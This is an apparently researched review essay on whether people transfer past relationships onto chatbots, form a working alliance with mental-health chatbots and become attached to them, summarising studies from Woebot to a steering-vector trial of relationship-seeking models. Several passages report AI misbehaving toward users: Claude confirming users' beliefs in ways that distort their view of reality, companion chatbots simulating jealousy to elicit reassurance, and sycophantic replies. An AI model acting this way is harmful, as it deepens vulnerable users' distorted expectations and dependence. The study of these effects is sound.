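Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings and intentions to things, could make people warm to a chatbot even if they transfer nothing from past relationships. Heng and Zhang found that attachment anxiety predicted problematic use among people with a strong tendency to anthropomorphize, but not among people with a weak one. That result is also consistent with transference, because a chatbot is unlikely to remind someone of their father unless they see it as a person. Other findings on anthropomorphism conflict. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, found more such use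 among people who perceived the AI as warm or sentient, but in the study that followed users over time, seeing the chatbot as human or lifelike did not predict dependence.

People also form one-sided ties with celebrities and fictional characters. Attachment anxiety, but not avoidance, predicts how strong these ties feel, and Wang and colleagues found the same pattern for emotional engagement with ChatGPT. The attachment findings therefore give no reason to think that chatbots provoke anything more personal than a favourite singer does. But Saracini and colleagues note that a chatbot, unlike a singer, answers and adapts. A user's expectations can therefore affect a chatbot's replies, whereas a fan who expects coldness from a singer can't make the singer colder.

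When people seem to transfer an old relationship pattern onto a chatbot, the hardest alternative explanation to exclude is that they are responding to the chatbot's actual behavior. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people felt close to a chatbot mainly because its replies made them feel understood and validated. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes romantic chatbots that simulate jealousy and insecurity, so that users have to keep assuring them that the relationship will last. A man who grew up soothing a fragile mother might feel responsible for such a chatbot's simulated moods, but so might someone without that history, because its messages prompt users to reassure it.

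Novák's account of talking to Claude raises the same difficulty. At one point he experienced it as the voice of a scolding conscience, but Claude had begun by criticising his argument, so his reaction may reflect transference, Claude's conduct, or both. Researchers can separate the two influences by varying the chatbot's conduct and randomly assigning users to each version, as one trial of relationship-seeking behaviour did.

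A chatbot's behavior can't fully explain how people respond to it, since users of the same few Claude models range from indifferent to devoted. But loneliness could explain that range as easily as transference. Hostile or fearful reactions would be better evidence of transference than warm ones, because developers train chatbots to be agreeable. If a user finds a polite reply mocking and nobody else does, that impression must come from the user. Researchers have mostly asked about comfort, trust and dependence, so they have collected little evidence of this kind.

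### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have applied Andersen's method to chatbot users or coded their accounts of a chatbot for relationship themes as Luborsky did with patients, though neither would be especially difficult.

Participants would first describe a parent or former partner, as in Andersen's experiments, including habits that can show in writing, such as answering a question with a question. They would also tell the ten stories that raters need to identify each participant's theme. Weeks later, in a seemingly unrelated product test, each would exchange messages with a fully scripted chatbot that had several of the habits they had described. A control participant whose own parent had none of these habits would use the same chatbot.

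A memory test would then check whether participants falsely remembered the chatbot displaying the parent's traits. Participants would also say whether they expected it to accept or criticise them, and retell the exchange as a story. Raters who did not know which group each participant was in would compare this story with the participant's own theme and with a stranger's. Software could help if there were many stories, since *Core Conflictual Relationship* (2018) combined theme coding with statistical analysis of text.

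Half of each group should believe that a person is typing. If resemblance to the parent affected only those participants, transference would require people to believe that their partner is human. If it affected everyone, a machine could receive transference in the sense that Holohan and Fiske meant. If it affected nobody, a few written habits would probably be too weak a cue, so the result would have no bearing on machines. The experiment would need about 500 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) that disappeared once people knew they were talking to a machine. It would also need a group whose chatbot resembled an acquaintance, following Andersen's further comparison.

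### What takes the place of countertransference

Govrin's best example of what a chatbot would miss is his treatment of a patient he calls Rebecca, who came to him after her fourth failed relationship. She copied his appearance and way of speaking, and sent him gifts and many emails. He became foggy and withdrawn in their sessions. Supervision helped him realise that he was protecting himself from being absorbed by her, and he told her that they were both struggling to leave room for two separate people. She gradually began to see him as both close to her and separate from her.

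Govrin expects that a chatbot would have taken Rebecca's compliments and borrowed phrases as signs that things were going well, though he concedes he can't know this, since she never tried one. A language model could detect much of what he noticed, such as a flood of messages or copied phrases, from the text alone. But it would lack the discomfort that prompted him to ask what they meant.

Without that discomfort, a chatbot may follow the user's lead. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that in conversations with companion chatbots, each measured emotion rose in the chatbot's replies when it rose in the user's messages. The paper calls this amplification, but it is closer to weak mirroring, since the chatbot's score rose by only 0.09 to 0.33 for every one-unit increase in the user's.

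A chatbot can confirm a user's expectations about relationships just by mirroring them. Suppose a woman who expects people to leave her tells a chatbot that her boyfriend took six hours to answer a message, and asks whether he is losing interest. A model that mirrors her worry will agree that six hours is a bad sign. A therapist might remember that she had the same fear when he moved an appointment. He would ask her what she thinks happens when people are slow to reply, rather than confirm the fear or rush to soothe it. Saracini and colleagues call the chatbot's pattern "emotional looping", in which each exchange strengthens the expectation the user brings to the next.

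Sharma and colleagues found similar conversations. In about 7,200 of the 1.5 million they studied, or only about 0.5%, Claude was at moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The risk usually came from Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, most often about what another person thought or felt. Most of these conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. Nobody checked whether the users had held similar beliefs about earlier partners or friends.

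Because a chatbot has no countertransference, it doesn't tire of people or retaliate. Someone who provokes others into rejecting him may get steadier treatment from it than from most of his acquaintances. Essig describes a patient from an abusive family, a young woman in a high-stress finance job who responded to routine criticism by harming herself. She turns to Claude throughout the day for reassurance and for kinder interpretations of what people have said to her, and over the past year she has improved significantly. Essig credits Claude with much of the improvement. But she was also seeing Essig, and she works at remembering that Claude is a program that doesn't care about her, so we can't tell from her case what the reassurance would have done alone.

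## The working alliance with therapists and with chatbots

People might work well with a chatbot without transferring anything onto it from past relationships. Researchers have tested how well people work with chatbots far more often than they have tested transference.

### The questionnaire

Researchers who study chatbots mostly use the WAI-SR, the short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory. It has 12 statements, four each about goals, tasks and the bond. Patients rate each one from 1 to 5, with higher ratings meaning a stronger alliance. One goal statement is that patient and therapist agree on what the patient should work on. A task statement is that the sessions have made it clearer to the patient how to change, and a bond statement is that the therapist likes the patient. Researchers average the four ratings in each group to get a subscale score, and all 12 to get an overall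 score.

The overall score can hide large differences between bond, goals and tasks. The woman who fears the underground, likes her therapist and thinks the exercises are pointless might average 5 for bond, 4 for goals and 2 for tasks. Her overall score would be 3.7, the same as that of a patient who is mildly satisfied with all three.

People who agree with one statement on the WAI-SR tend to agree with the others. Scores also correlate at more than 0.64 with scores on another well-known alliance questionnaire, according to *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*. That is decent agreement, though at a correlation of 0.64 two questionnaires share less than half of their variance.

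### Alliance and improvement in human therapy

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies from four decades, with more than 30,000 patients. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to improve more. The average correlation was r = 0.278, so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variance in outcomes (r² = 0.077).

The average correlation has hardly changed in 30 years. Earlier meta-analyses, starting in 1991, put it between 0.21 and 0.28, and only 2% of the results that Flückiger and colleagues collected were negative. Single studies vary far more. One study of 23 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder found a correlation of 0.69, while another of 290 people with depression found none. Some of this variation may arise because the studies used 39 different questionnaires. A single trial of a chatbot could therefore differ greatly from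 0.28 by chance or because of how it measured alliance.

In 23 studies of therapy over the internet, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.275. This is relevant to Govrin's objection that a chatbot has no body and can't sit with a patient in silence, because a therapist who only writes messages can't sit with the patient either. The result is good evidence that an alliance doesn't require two people in the same room. But internet therapy often consists of online exercises with a human therapist who reads the patient's answers and replies, so the result is much weaker evidence that a patient can form an alliance with a program.

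### Whether a good alliance causes improvement

Patients who feel better have reason to like their therapist and to think the exercises worthwhile, so improvement could lead to a good alliance as easily as the reverse. Patients with milder problems may also find it easier to get on with a therapist and to recover.

Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, examined the second possibility. They analyzed 60 samples, totaling 6,061 patients, in which researchers had also measured patients' characteristics at the start or aspects of the treatment, such as the therapist's competence. The correlation between alliance and outcome stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without adjustment for these factors, so the measured differences between patients explain little of the link. But the adjustment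 can't rule out that early improvement comes before a good alliance, because measurements taken at the start can't show whether a patient feels better in the second week.

To find out whether a stronger alliance comes before or after an improvement in symptoms, researchers have to track both from one session to the next. Flückiger and others have pooled such records from individual patients in many studies. When a patient rated the alliance higher than usual, her symptoms tended to be milder at the next session, and after her symptoms eased, she tended to rate the alliance higher. Each seems to improve the other. Comparing a patient only with herself removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as an agreeable temperament, but something that changes from week to week, such as a new job, could still affect both the alliance and her symptoms.

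Whether alliance predicts outcome also depends on when it is measured. In *Internet‐Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder*, a trial of online treatment with human therapists, alliance in any single week did not correlate significantly with the outcome, but a rise in the therapist's rating over the course of treatment did. Therapists who work online see little of their patients except how much of the programme they complete, so these ratings may partly measure the patients' effort.

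A stronger alliance may also help by keeping people in treatment. *Dropout and therapeutic alliance* (2010) combined 11 studies with 1,301 patients and found that those with a weaker alliance were more likely to drop out (d = 0.55). The link was stronger in longer treatments. Dropout also distorts later measurements of alliance, because the average score rises when patients with low scores leave, even if nobody's alliance has improved.

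### Predictions for chatbots

If an alliance with a chatbot works like one with a therapist, people who use a chatbot for support should report an alliance on the standard questionnaire. The alliance should form within days or a few conversations, since patients and therapists can sometimes establish one almost at once. A stronger alliance should predict more benefit, but only modestly, with a correlation of roughly 0.28. Users who report a weak alliance should be the most likely to stop using the chatbot.

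### Early scores from chatbot users

The first two predictions seemed to come true before mental health chatbots used generative AI. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 36,070 Woebot users. Within five days of first using the app, users rated their alliance with it at an average of 3.36 overall and 3.84 for bond. Published bond scores were 4.0 for individual cognitive behavioural therapy and 3.8 for group therapy. Even users who screened positive for the most severe depression averaged 3.78 for bond. All the authors worked for Woebot's developer.

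Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, got similar results from 1,205 users with symptoms of anxiety or depression. Users can type freely, but Wysa answers with text written by its staff. The average alliance score was 3.64 within five days of installation. The 226 people who answered again three days later averaged 3.75, which was not a significant change. Beatty and colleagues also searched conversations for signs of a bond. One user called Wysa the only person who helped and listened. They found that 212 users expressed gratitude and 15 complained of being misunderstood or of repetition.

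Chatbots built on language models have scored about as well. Clare, a German chatbot that talks to people by telephone and text, averaged 3.76 in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025). The survey covered 527 people who had signed up after seeing online advertisements, but only 348 rated the alliance. They did so three to five days after starting, and the minimum contact was one introductory call of about three to six minutes, so some of the ratings must be first impressions.

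The Therabot trial measured alliance after longer chatbot use. Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, reports that the chatbot users' average WAI-SR score was about 3.6 and describes this as moderate. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, 61 people used an AI tool designed for questioning unhelpful beliefs. They used it about seven times each and rated their alliance with it as moderately strong.

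Alliance with a chatbot does not seem to grow much after the first week. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI therapies for social anxiety, one psychodynamic and one cognitive behavioural. Users rated the alliance every week, and average ratings rose from about 22 to about 25 by the fourth week. The ratings barely differed between the two therapies, although psychodynamic therapists pay much more attention to the relationship.

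These products were all built for mental health, but Bernaerts gave a six-item questionnaire on digital alliance to Belgian respondents who mostly used ChatGPT. Scores can range from 6 to 42, with a midpoint of 24. Students averaged 26.4 and the general public 29.1, or roughly 3.3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale. So ChatGPT users report an alliance too, though not a strong one. People with higher scores also used chatbots for support more often (a rank correlation of 0.36 among students and 0.26 among the public). This could mean that alliance encourages use, or that people keep using what they like.

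An average score doesn't show how many people feel no bond with a chatbot. Xu (2025), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, used diaries and weekly interviews instead of a questionnaire. Twenty-six university students each used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two weeks. Eighteen described at least a light bond with one or both chatbots, and eight described none.

Whether students formed a bond depended a good deal on whether the chatbot's style matched what they wanted. At the time, Woebot steered the conversation and offered set replies, while Wysa waited for users to raise a topic and let them type freely. Some students wanted a guide and others wanted a listener, so the same chatbot could suit one student and irritate another. Students also cared whether the advice worked. Asking people about a relationship every week may encourage them to find one, so the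 count of eighteen is probably somewhat high.

### Whether alliance predicts benefit

Much less evidence exists on whether alliance with a chatbot predicts benefit. In the largest trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Afterwards, the chatbot users scored about 2.2 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than either other group. They also scored about 2 points lower for depression than the waiting-list group, but did no better on post-traumatic stress.

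Among the chatbot users, a stronger alliance was associated with more engagement (a standardised coefficient of 0.31) and fewer symptoms (−0.58). The second figure means the model predicts symptoms 0.58 standard deviations lower for someone whose alliance is one standard deviation above average. The correlation in human therapy is half that size, but the two numbers are not directly comparable, because models of the kind Shoshani and colleagues used can correct for measurement error, which makes links look stronger. ReachMD describes the link with symptoms as indirect. Alliance may have kept students using the chatbot, and using it may have helped them.

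Random assignment supports the claim that Kai reduced anxiety, but the study did not assign students to a strong or weak alliance. Some students may have warmed to the chatbot because they were already getting better. Students could also have had people in mind when they rated the chatbot, since a press release on EurekAlert! mentions a human support team available around the clock. The chatbot and group therapy had similar results for depression, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Kai's advantage over group therapy on anxiety is less impressive than it sounds, because group therapy did no better than the waiting list.

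A smaller study had a better sequence of measurements because it measured alliance before the outcome. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, followed 117 adults who had been diagnosed with cancer within the past five years. The participants used an app with relaxation exercises and a scripted chatbot called Lumy, which coached them once a week and helped them set their own targets. The team measured alliance in week 4 and distress in week 10.

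People with a stronger alliance in week 4 were less distressed in week 10 (r = −0.18, adjusted for distress at the start, age, sex and how much they expected the app to help). That is about 3% of the remaining differences in distress, compared with 8% in human therapy. The margin of error runs from −0.35 to 0.00, so the true link could be as strong as in human therapy or close to zero. Schläpfer and colleagues did not adjust for distress in week 4, so people who already felt calmer by then may have given Lumy a better score because of it.

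The least encouraging result comes from a follow-up study of people using the chatbot Clare, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026). It covered 53 people who were still using the chatbot and answering questionnaires after four weeks. The correlations between their alliance scores and depression, anxiety, loneliness and social anxiety were all between −0.20 and 0.20. However, a study this small would miss a correlation of 0.28 about half the time, so the result is only slight evidence against the prediction.

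For most other chatbots, nobody has tested whether alliance scores predict outcomes. Schläpfer and colleagues point out that recent research on AI chatbots had collected the scores without testing this. The existing results are equally consistent with a modest link, like the one found in human therapy, and a weaker one.

### Tasks and goals compared with the bond

Users tend to give chatbots better marks for the bond than for the work. The scores below are averages on the five-point scale.

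| Chatbot | People | When | Bond | Goals | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woebot | 36,070 | Within 5 days | 3.84 | 3.25 | 2.99 |
| Wysa | 1,205 | Within 5 days | 3.98 | 3.62 | 3.33 |
| Clare (those who stayed four weeks) | 53 | After 3 to 5 days | 3.39 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Lumy | 117 | Week 4 | 4.04 | 3.46 | 2.79 |

Yet the bond may be the part of the alliance that matters least to whether people benefit. In the study of Lumy, people who had given higher scores for tasks and goals tended to be less distressed in week 10 (r = −0.20 and −0.19). The correlation with bond was only −0.10 and could easily be due to chance. With 117 people, the difference between the task and bond correlations could also be due to chance, but Schläpfer and colleagues cite several studies of other digital treatments in which tasks also predicted outcomes best.

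They suggest a statistical reason for the weak result. At least a quarter of Lumy's users gave the highest possible bond score, so the questionnaire couldn't detect differences among them. Another suggestion is that agreeing on what to do produces the improvement, and feeling better then produces the bond. In the underground example, liking her therapist would then do little for the woman unless it led her to take a train.

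Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, found a similar pattern in Reddit posts. They collected 4.7 million posts from 47 mental health communities, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to August 2025. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed these to 5,126 posts in which people described using AI for emotional support or therapy, or asked about doing so. Language models then labelled each post for whether the AI helped with therapeutic activities such as reflection or coping (tasks), whether it served the writer's aims for their mental health (goals), and whether the writer felt supported, understood or safe (bond). The models also labelled the writer's overall attitude to the AI as positive, negative or neutral.

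Aghakhani and Rezapour used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each label was associated with attitude. This statistic is like a correlation for categories and runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association). The analysis excluded neutral posts and posts that did not mention the element in question.

| Element of the alliance | Posts | Link with attitude (V) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 2,414 | 0.93 |
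| Goals | 1,954 | 0.79 |
| Bond | 855 | 0.12 |

The V of 0.93 for tasks is too high to take at face value. A man who writes that ChatGPT talked him through a panic attack has described a task that went well and shown a positive attitude in the same sentence, so the two labels are almost bound to agree. The model also mislabeled some posts, scoring 0.71 for tasks and 0.64 for goals on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect when Aghakhani and Rezapour compared it with human readers. Errors usually weaken a correlation, so such a high V suggests that both labels partly reflect whether the writer was pleased.

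The low figure for bond is more informative. Poor labelling can't explain it, because the model identified bonds more accurately (0.78) than tasks or goals. A writer who felt supported by the AI was also expressing something close to approval, so the overlap that inflated the other figures should have inflated this one. It stayed low partly because people with a strong bond sometimes complained about the bond, often because they felt dependent on the AI.

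Posts that showed poor agreement on tasks and goals and a weak bond came more often from people who used AI for companionship. This follows partly from Bordin's definition of the alliance, which assumes that two parties are working towards something. Someone who chats with a companion app to pass the evening has no task or goal to agree on, and would have trouble answering the task and goal items that make up two-thirds of the WAI-SR.

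Reddit users who compared AI with human therapy judged it worse in 639 posts, better in 163 and a useful addition in 478. Reddit users who write about AI and mental health are not typical of everyone who confides in a chatbot, and their posts record their opinions, not whether they recovered.

### Whether similar scores mean a similar relationship

Woebot's developers concluded that its users' bonds were at a human level, but the comparison behind that claim is loose. Darcy and colleagues compared only the bond, Woebot's best subscale, and took the human scores from other people's studies. So did Beatty and colleagues, whose comparison groups included 88 outpatients and 26 people in group therapy. The human patients had usually been in treatment for weeks, while the chatbot users had had the app for at most five days. One of the studies that Beatty and colleagues cite found an average bond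 of 3.6 among 24 depressed patients in face-to-face therapy, which is lower than Wysa's 3.98. Averages from such different groups probably can't show whether chatbots or therapists form better bonds.

The people who answer are also unusual. About a fifth of eligible new Woebot users completed the questionnaires. Wysa invited 67,215 new users and ended up with 1,205, partly because it excluded anyone without symptoms. Someone who finds a chatbot useless can delete it on the first evening, but a patient who dislikes her therapist has often booked another appointment and may stay long enough to give a low score. The chatbot averages therefore probably leave out a larger share of dissatisfied people than the therapist averages do.

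Rewording the questionnaire also makes its scores harder to interpret. Researchers usually adapt the WAI-SR by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name, so Woebot's users rated whether they believed Woebot liked them. The average was 3.89, and the statement that they and Woebot respected each other averaged 4.20. Woebot regularly reminded users that it was a robot, but some may have believed that it liked them anyway. Others may have meant that its messages were friendly, or gone along with the fiction as Essig describes. Schäfer and colleagues warn that such ratings could reflect expectations or simply satisfaction with the product. Woebot scored lowest, at 2.53, on whether the sessions had shown users how they might change, a statement that means much the same for a program as for a person. Five days may have been too short for users to learn how to change, although it was also a short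 time to develop mutual respect.

In both studies, the chatbot itself asked users the questions in the middle of a conversation. Most patients would answer politely if a therapist asked them face to face whether they thought he liked them. People may feel less need to be polite to a program, but nobody has tested how much the scores would fall if users received the questionnaire separately.

Conversation seems to add something to the alliance users report, though less than the label "human-level" implies. In a trial described in the review that covers Therabot, users reported a significantly stronger alliance with a chatbot called XiaoE than a comparison group did with an e-book. Woebot's bond scores were also higher than those in an earlier study of online therapy without a chatbot. Politeness and a willingness to rate anything therefore do not fully explain the high scores.

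The follow-up of Clare's users gives the best reason to distrust early alliance scores. In human therapy, patients with a weaker alliance are more likely to leave, but the Clare users who remained in the analysis had started with lower scores than those who did not. The 348 people who rated the alliance in the first days gave it an average of 3.76. Of these, 53 met the conditions for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one, and their initial averages were 3.20 and 2.91. The 295 who did not reach the four-week analysis must therefore have started at an average of about 3.9.

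Some people who gave Clare generous early ratings may have signed up out of curiosity, or for the €15 that participants received, and never meant to use it again. Among those who stayed, people who sent more messages tended to report a weaker alliance, the opposite of what Bernaerts found for frequency of use. The published figures contain a mistake, since they include three people from Germany in the eight-week group but none in the four-week group from which it was drawn. Unless the mistake extends to the alliance scores, a good score in the first week does little to predict whether somebody will still be using the chatbot in the fourth.

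## Attachment to a chatbot and what happens when it is lost

A patient can work well with a therapist without missing him afterwards. If she has also become attached to him, the end of therapy may itself hurt.

### The four functions of an attachment bond

In classic attachment theory, an attachment bond serves four functions (Dolan, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, 2026). The person tries to stay close to a particular figure, turns to them as a safe haven when distressed, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress at separation. A toddler in a playground may show all four when he keeps his mother in sight, runs to her when he falls, climbs higher because she is there, and cries when she walks away.

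Attachment requires a bond with a particular figure as well as comfort. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night but would switch to Gemini without feeling any loss has a safe haven of sorts, but no bond with ChatGPT.

Attachment also differs from emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot that is hard to control or crowds out other parts of life. A widower who talks to a companion app every evening and sees his friends at weekends may be attached without being dependent. The reverse may be true of a student who can't stop asking chatbots about her exam nerves and doesn't care which one answers.

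### Patients' attachment to therapists, and how therapy ends

In 1995 the psychologist Brent Mallinckrodt and colleagues published the Client Attachment to Therapist Scale, on which patients rate 36 statements about their therapist. The ratings give three scores. Patients with a high secure score find the therapist responsive and feel safe enough to talk about frightening things. Patients with a high avoidant-fearful score expect disapproval or rejection and hold back. Patients with a high preoccupied-merged score long for more contact, would like a relationship outside therapy, and may brood about the therapist's other patients.

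Secure attachment scores correlate strongly with alliance scores, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Preoccupied attachment scores have little correlation with alliance scores. A patient who thinks about her therapist all week can therefore get an unremarkable score on the WAI-SR, and a user who thinks about a chatbot that much probably could too.

Mallinckrodt and others later looked for signs of a secure base among 38 patients in brief therapy. Patients who were more securely attached to their therapist rated their sessions as deeper, as we would expect if security helps people look at painful things. But the study was small, and good sessions could just as easily have made patients feel secure.

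Therapists usually try to plan the end of therapy with the patient. They agree on a date some weeks ahead, review what has changed, talk about any sadness or anger, and decide what the patient will do if the problem returns. In a 1987 survey by Marx and Gelso, most former clients of a university counselling centre had felt good about finishing, although psychoanalysts traditionally treated this stage as a loss to mourn.

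In 2011 Sarah Knox and colleagues published interviews with 12 people about how their therapy had ended. Those with good memories had usually planned the ending with their therapist, while those with bad memories tended to describe an abrupt break, often after a rupture. A relationship already in trouble could explain both the abruptness and the bad memory. A randomized trial would test this, but it would be unethical to end some patients' therapy abruptly for research.

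### Predictions for chatbots

If people become attached to chatbots as they do to therapists, secure use should help them do more in the rest of their lives. A woman might rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot, have it with her sister, and need the chatbot less afterwards. Anxious use, the counterpart of a high preoccupied score, should lead people to withdraw from the rest of their lives. The same woman might ask the chatbot whether her sister is angry, feel better for an hour, ask again, and keep putting off the call. Losing the chatbot abruptly should hurt more than losing it after a warning and time to prepare.

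### Comfort, closeness and exploration

The safe haven is the easiest attachment function to find. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, describes people who turned to their partners during emotional breakdowns and between therapy sessions. One man wanted somebody to listen and tell him they understood, without giving advice.

Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio of Waseda University tried to measure attachment to AI with a questionnaire, the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale. Like questionnaires about human relationships, it gives each person one score for anxiety and one for avoidance. In their 2025 study, about three-quarters of participants turned to AI for advice, and 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence.

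The scale measures anxiety and avoidance in a relationship with an AI, but it doesn't establish that the relationship exists. Someone with low scores on both could be securely attached to the AI, or could see it as software and have little feeling about it. Asking an AI for advice is also weak evidence that it serves as a safe haven, because people ask search engines for advice too.

Evidence that people seek closeness to a chatbot is weaker. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students paired with a person were the most likely to carry on afterwards, followed by chatbot users and then journal-keepers. The chatbot ranked below the human partners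 even though it had expressed more empathy. Some users show much stronger signs of seeking closeness, such as those in Sharma and colleagues' study who kept files of shared memories.

The secure base is the function with the least support. Someone using a chatbot as a secure base would be expected to find people easier to deal with, but some findings point the other way. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* thought relationships with AI were far better than those with people because AI is nearly always positive. An agreeable chatbot may also make other people seem like hard work over time, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports.

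Taking a chatbot away is another way to test whether it serves as a secure base. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services. The two-week group had more in-person contact than the one-day group (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations), whereas losing a secure base should have made them venture out less. Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas.

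But probably few of the participants were attached to ChatGPT. 84% used it most often to get things done, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations collected were relationships or personal reflection. The experiment shows that an assistant can displace ordinary contact with people even without attachment, but not how a companion chatbot affects someone who is attached to it.

The predictions about secure and anxious use remain nearly untested. *The AI Amplifier Effect*, based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that the same systems intensify whatever emotional state each user is already in. This is roughly what attachment theory would predict, though people looking back on a romance may misjudge cause and effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among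 people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions. This fits the idea that some use narrows people's lives, but people with few ties and low wellbeing may also be the most likely to seek such support. A proper test would measure how securely people are attached to a chatbot and then follow their friendships for a year.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of robots, scripted chatbots and generative AI from 2010 to 2025 against the strict definition, and judged that none established true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Dolan notes that in one of the 12, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported satisfies at most one of the four functions.

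Their conclusion concerns what researchers have measured, so it leaves open whether some users are attached. The set of studies is also not exhaustive. The records of the original search had not survived, and the team later had to check each study against published records. Still, "attachment" in a paper's title often means warmth or frequent use, so the questionnaire items are worth checking.

### A trial of relationship-seeking behaviour

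The evidence is much better for the remaining function, distress at separation, because one team changed a chatbot's behaviour and measured what happened. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 UK adults, the same sample AISI used for its figures on emotional use. They tested what happens when a model invites a personal relationship by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, disclosing things about itself and showing personal interest in the user.

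Telling a model to be warm is an unreliable way to do this, because users can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues intervened inside the model instead. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The team trained a further list of numbers, a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They then added the vector at one of the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose inner workings are open to researchers:

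steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At 1 the model is at its warmest and most personal, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is formal and distant. When simulated users asked for a different style midway through a conversation, models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

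The team randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The figures below are on scales from 0 to 100 and compare the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

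| Outcome | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the model | +10.3 |
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal things | +2.5 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |

The study measured separation distress by agreement with a single statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement could partly reflect sadness about losing an easy paid task, but everyone was losing the same task, so that loss can't explain the difference between doses. Six points is a modest shift in agreement with one statement, and is far from evidence of grief.

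The effect of warmth on attachment peaked at a λ of 0.5 and was weaker at 1, perhaps because the model's claims of lived experience put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they became more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model behaved like Llama at a λ of about 0.3, not far below the level that produced the most attachment. Memory of past conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

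Over the course of the trial, people came to like the warm versions of the model less but want them more. In the first session, they found these relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen by about 3 points and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much. Separation distress rose by nearly 2 points a week in all conditions, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. People also felt less understood over time.

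Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the model more and like it less over the month. They call this a sign of dependency and compare it with addiction, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who had a relationship-seeking model than among those who had a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional person in every 23. Among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, it was one additional person in every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding model.

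"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The main analysis counted only whether each person's scores rose or fell, so someone who tired slightly of the model and felt a bit sad in the last week would fit the pattern. The warm versions also started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall. Nobody measured whether these participants had trouble stopping or neglected other parts of their lives.

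At the end, the team told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Across all versions, 44% said goodbye. Those who did had averaged 66 on separation distress, compared with 36 for those who didn't, which suggests that the sadness question measured something real.

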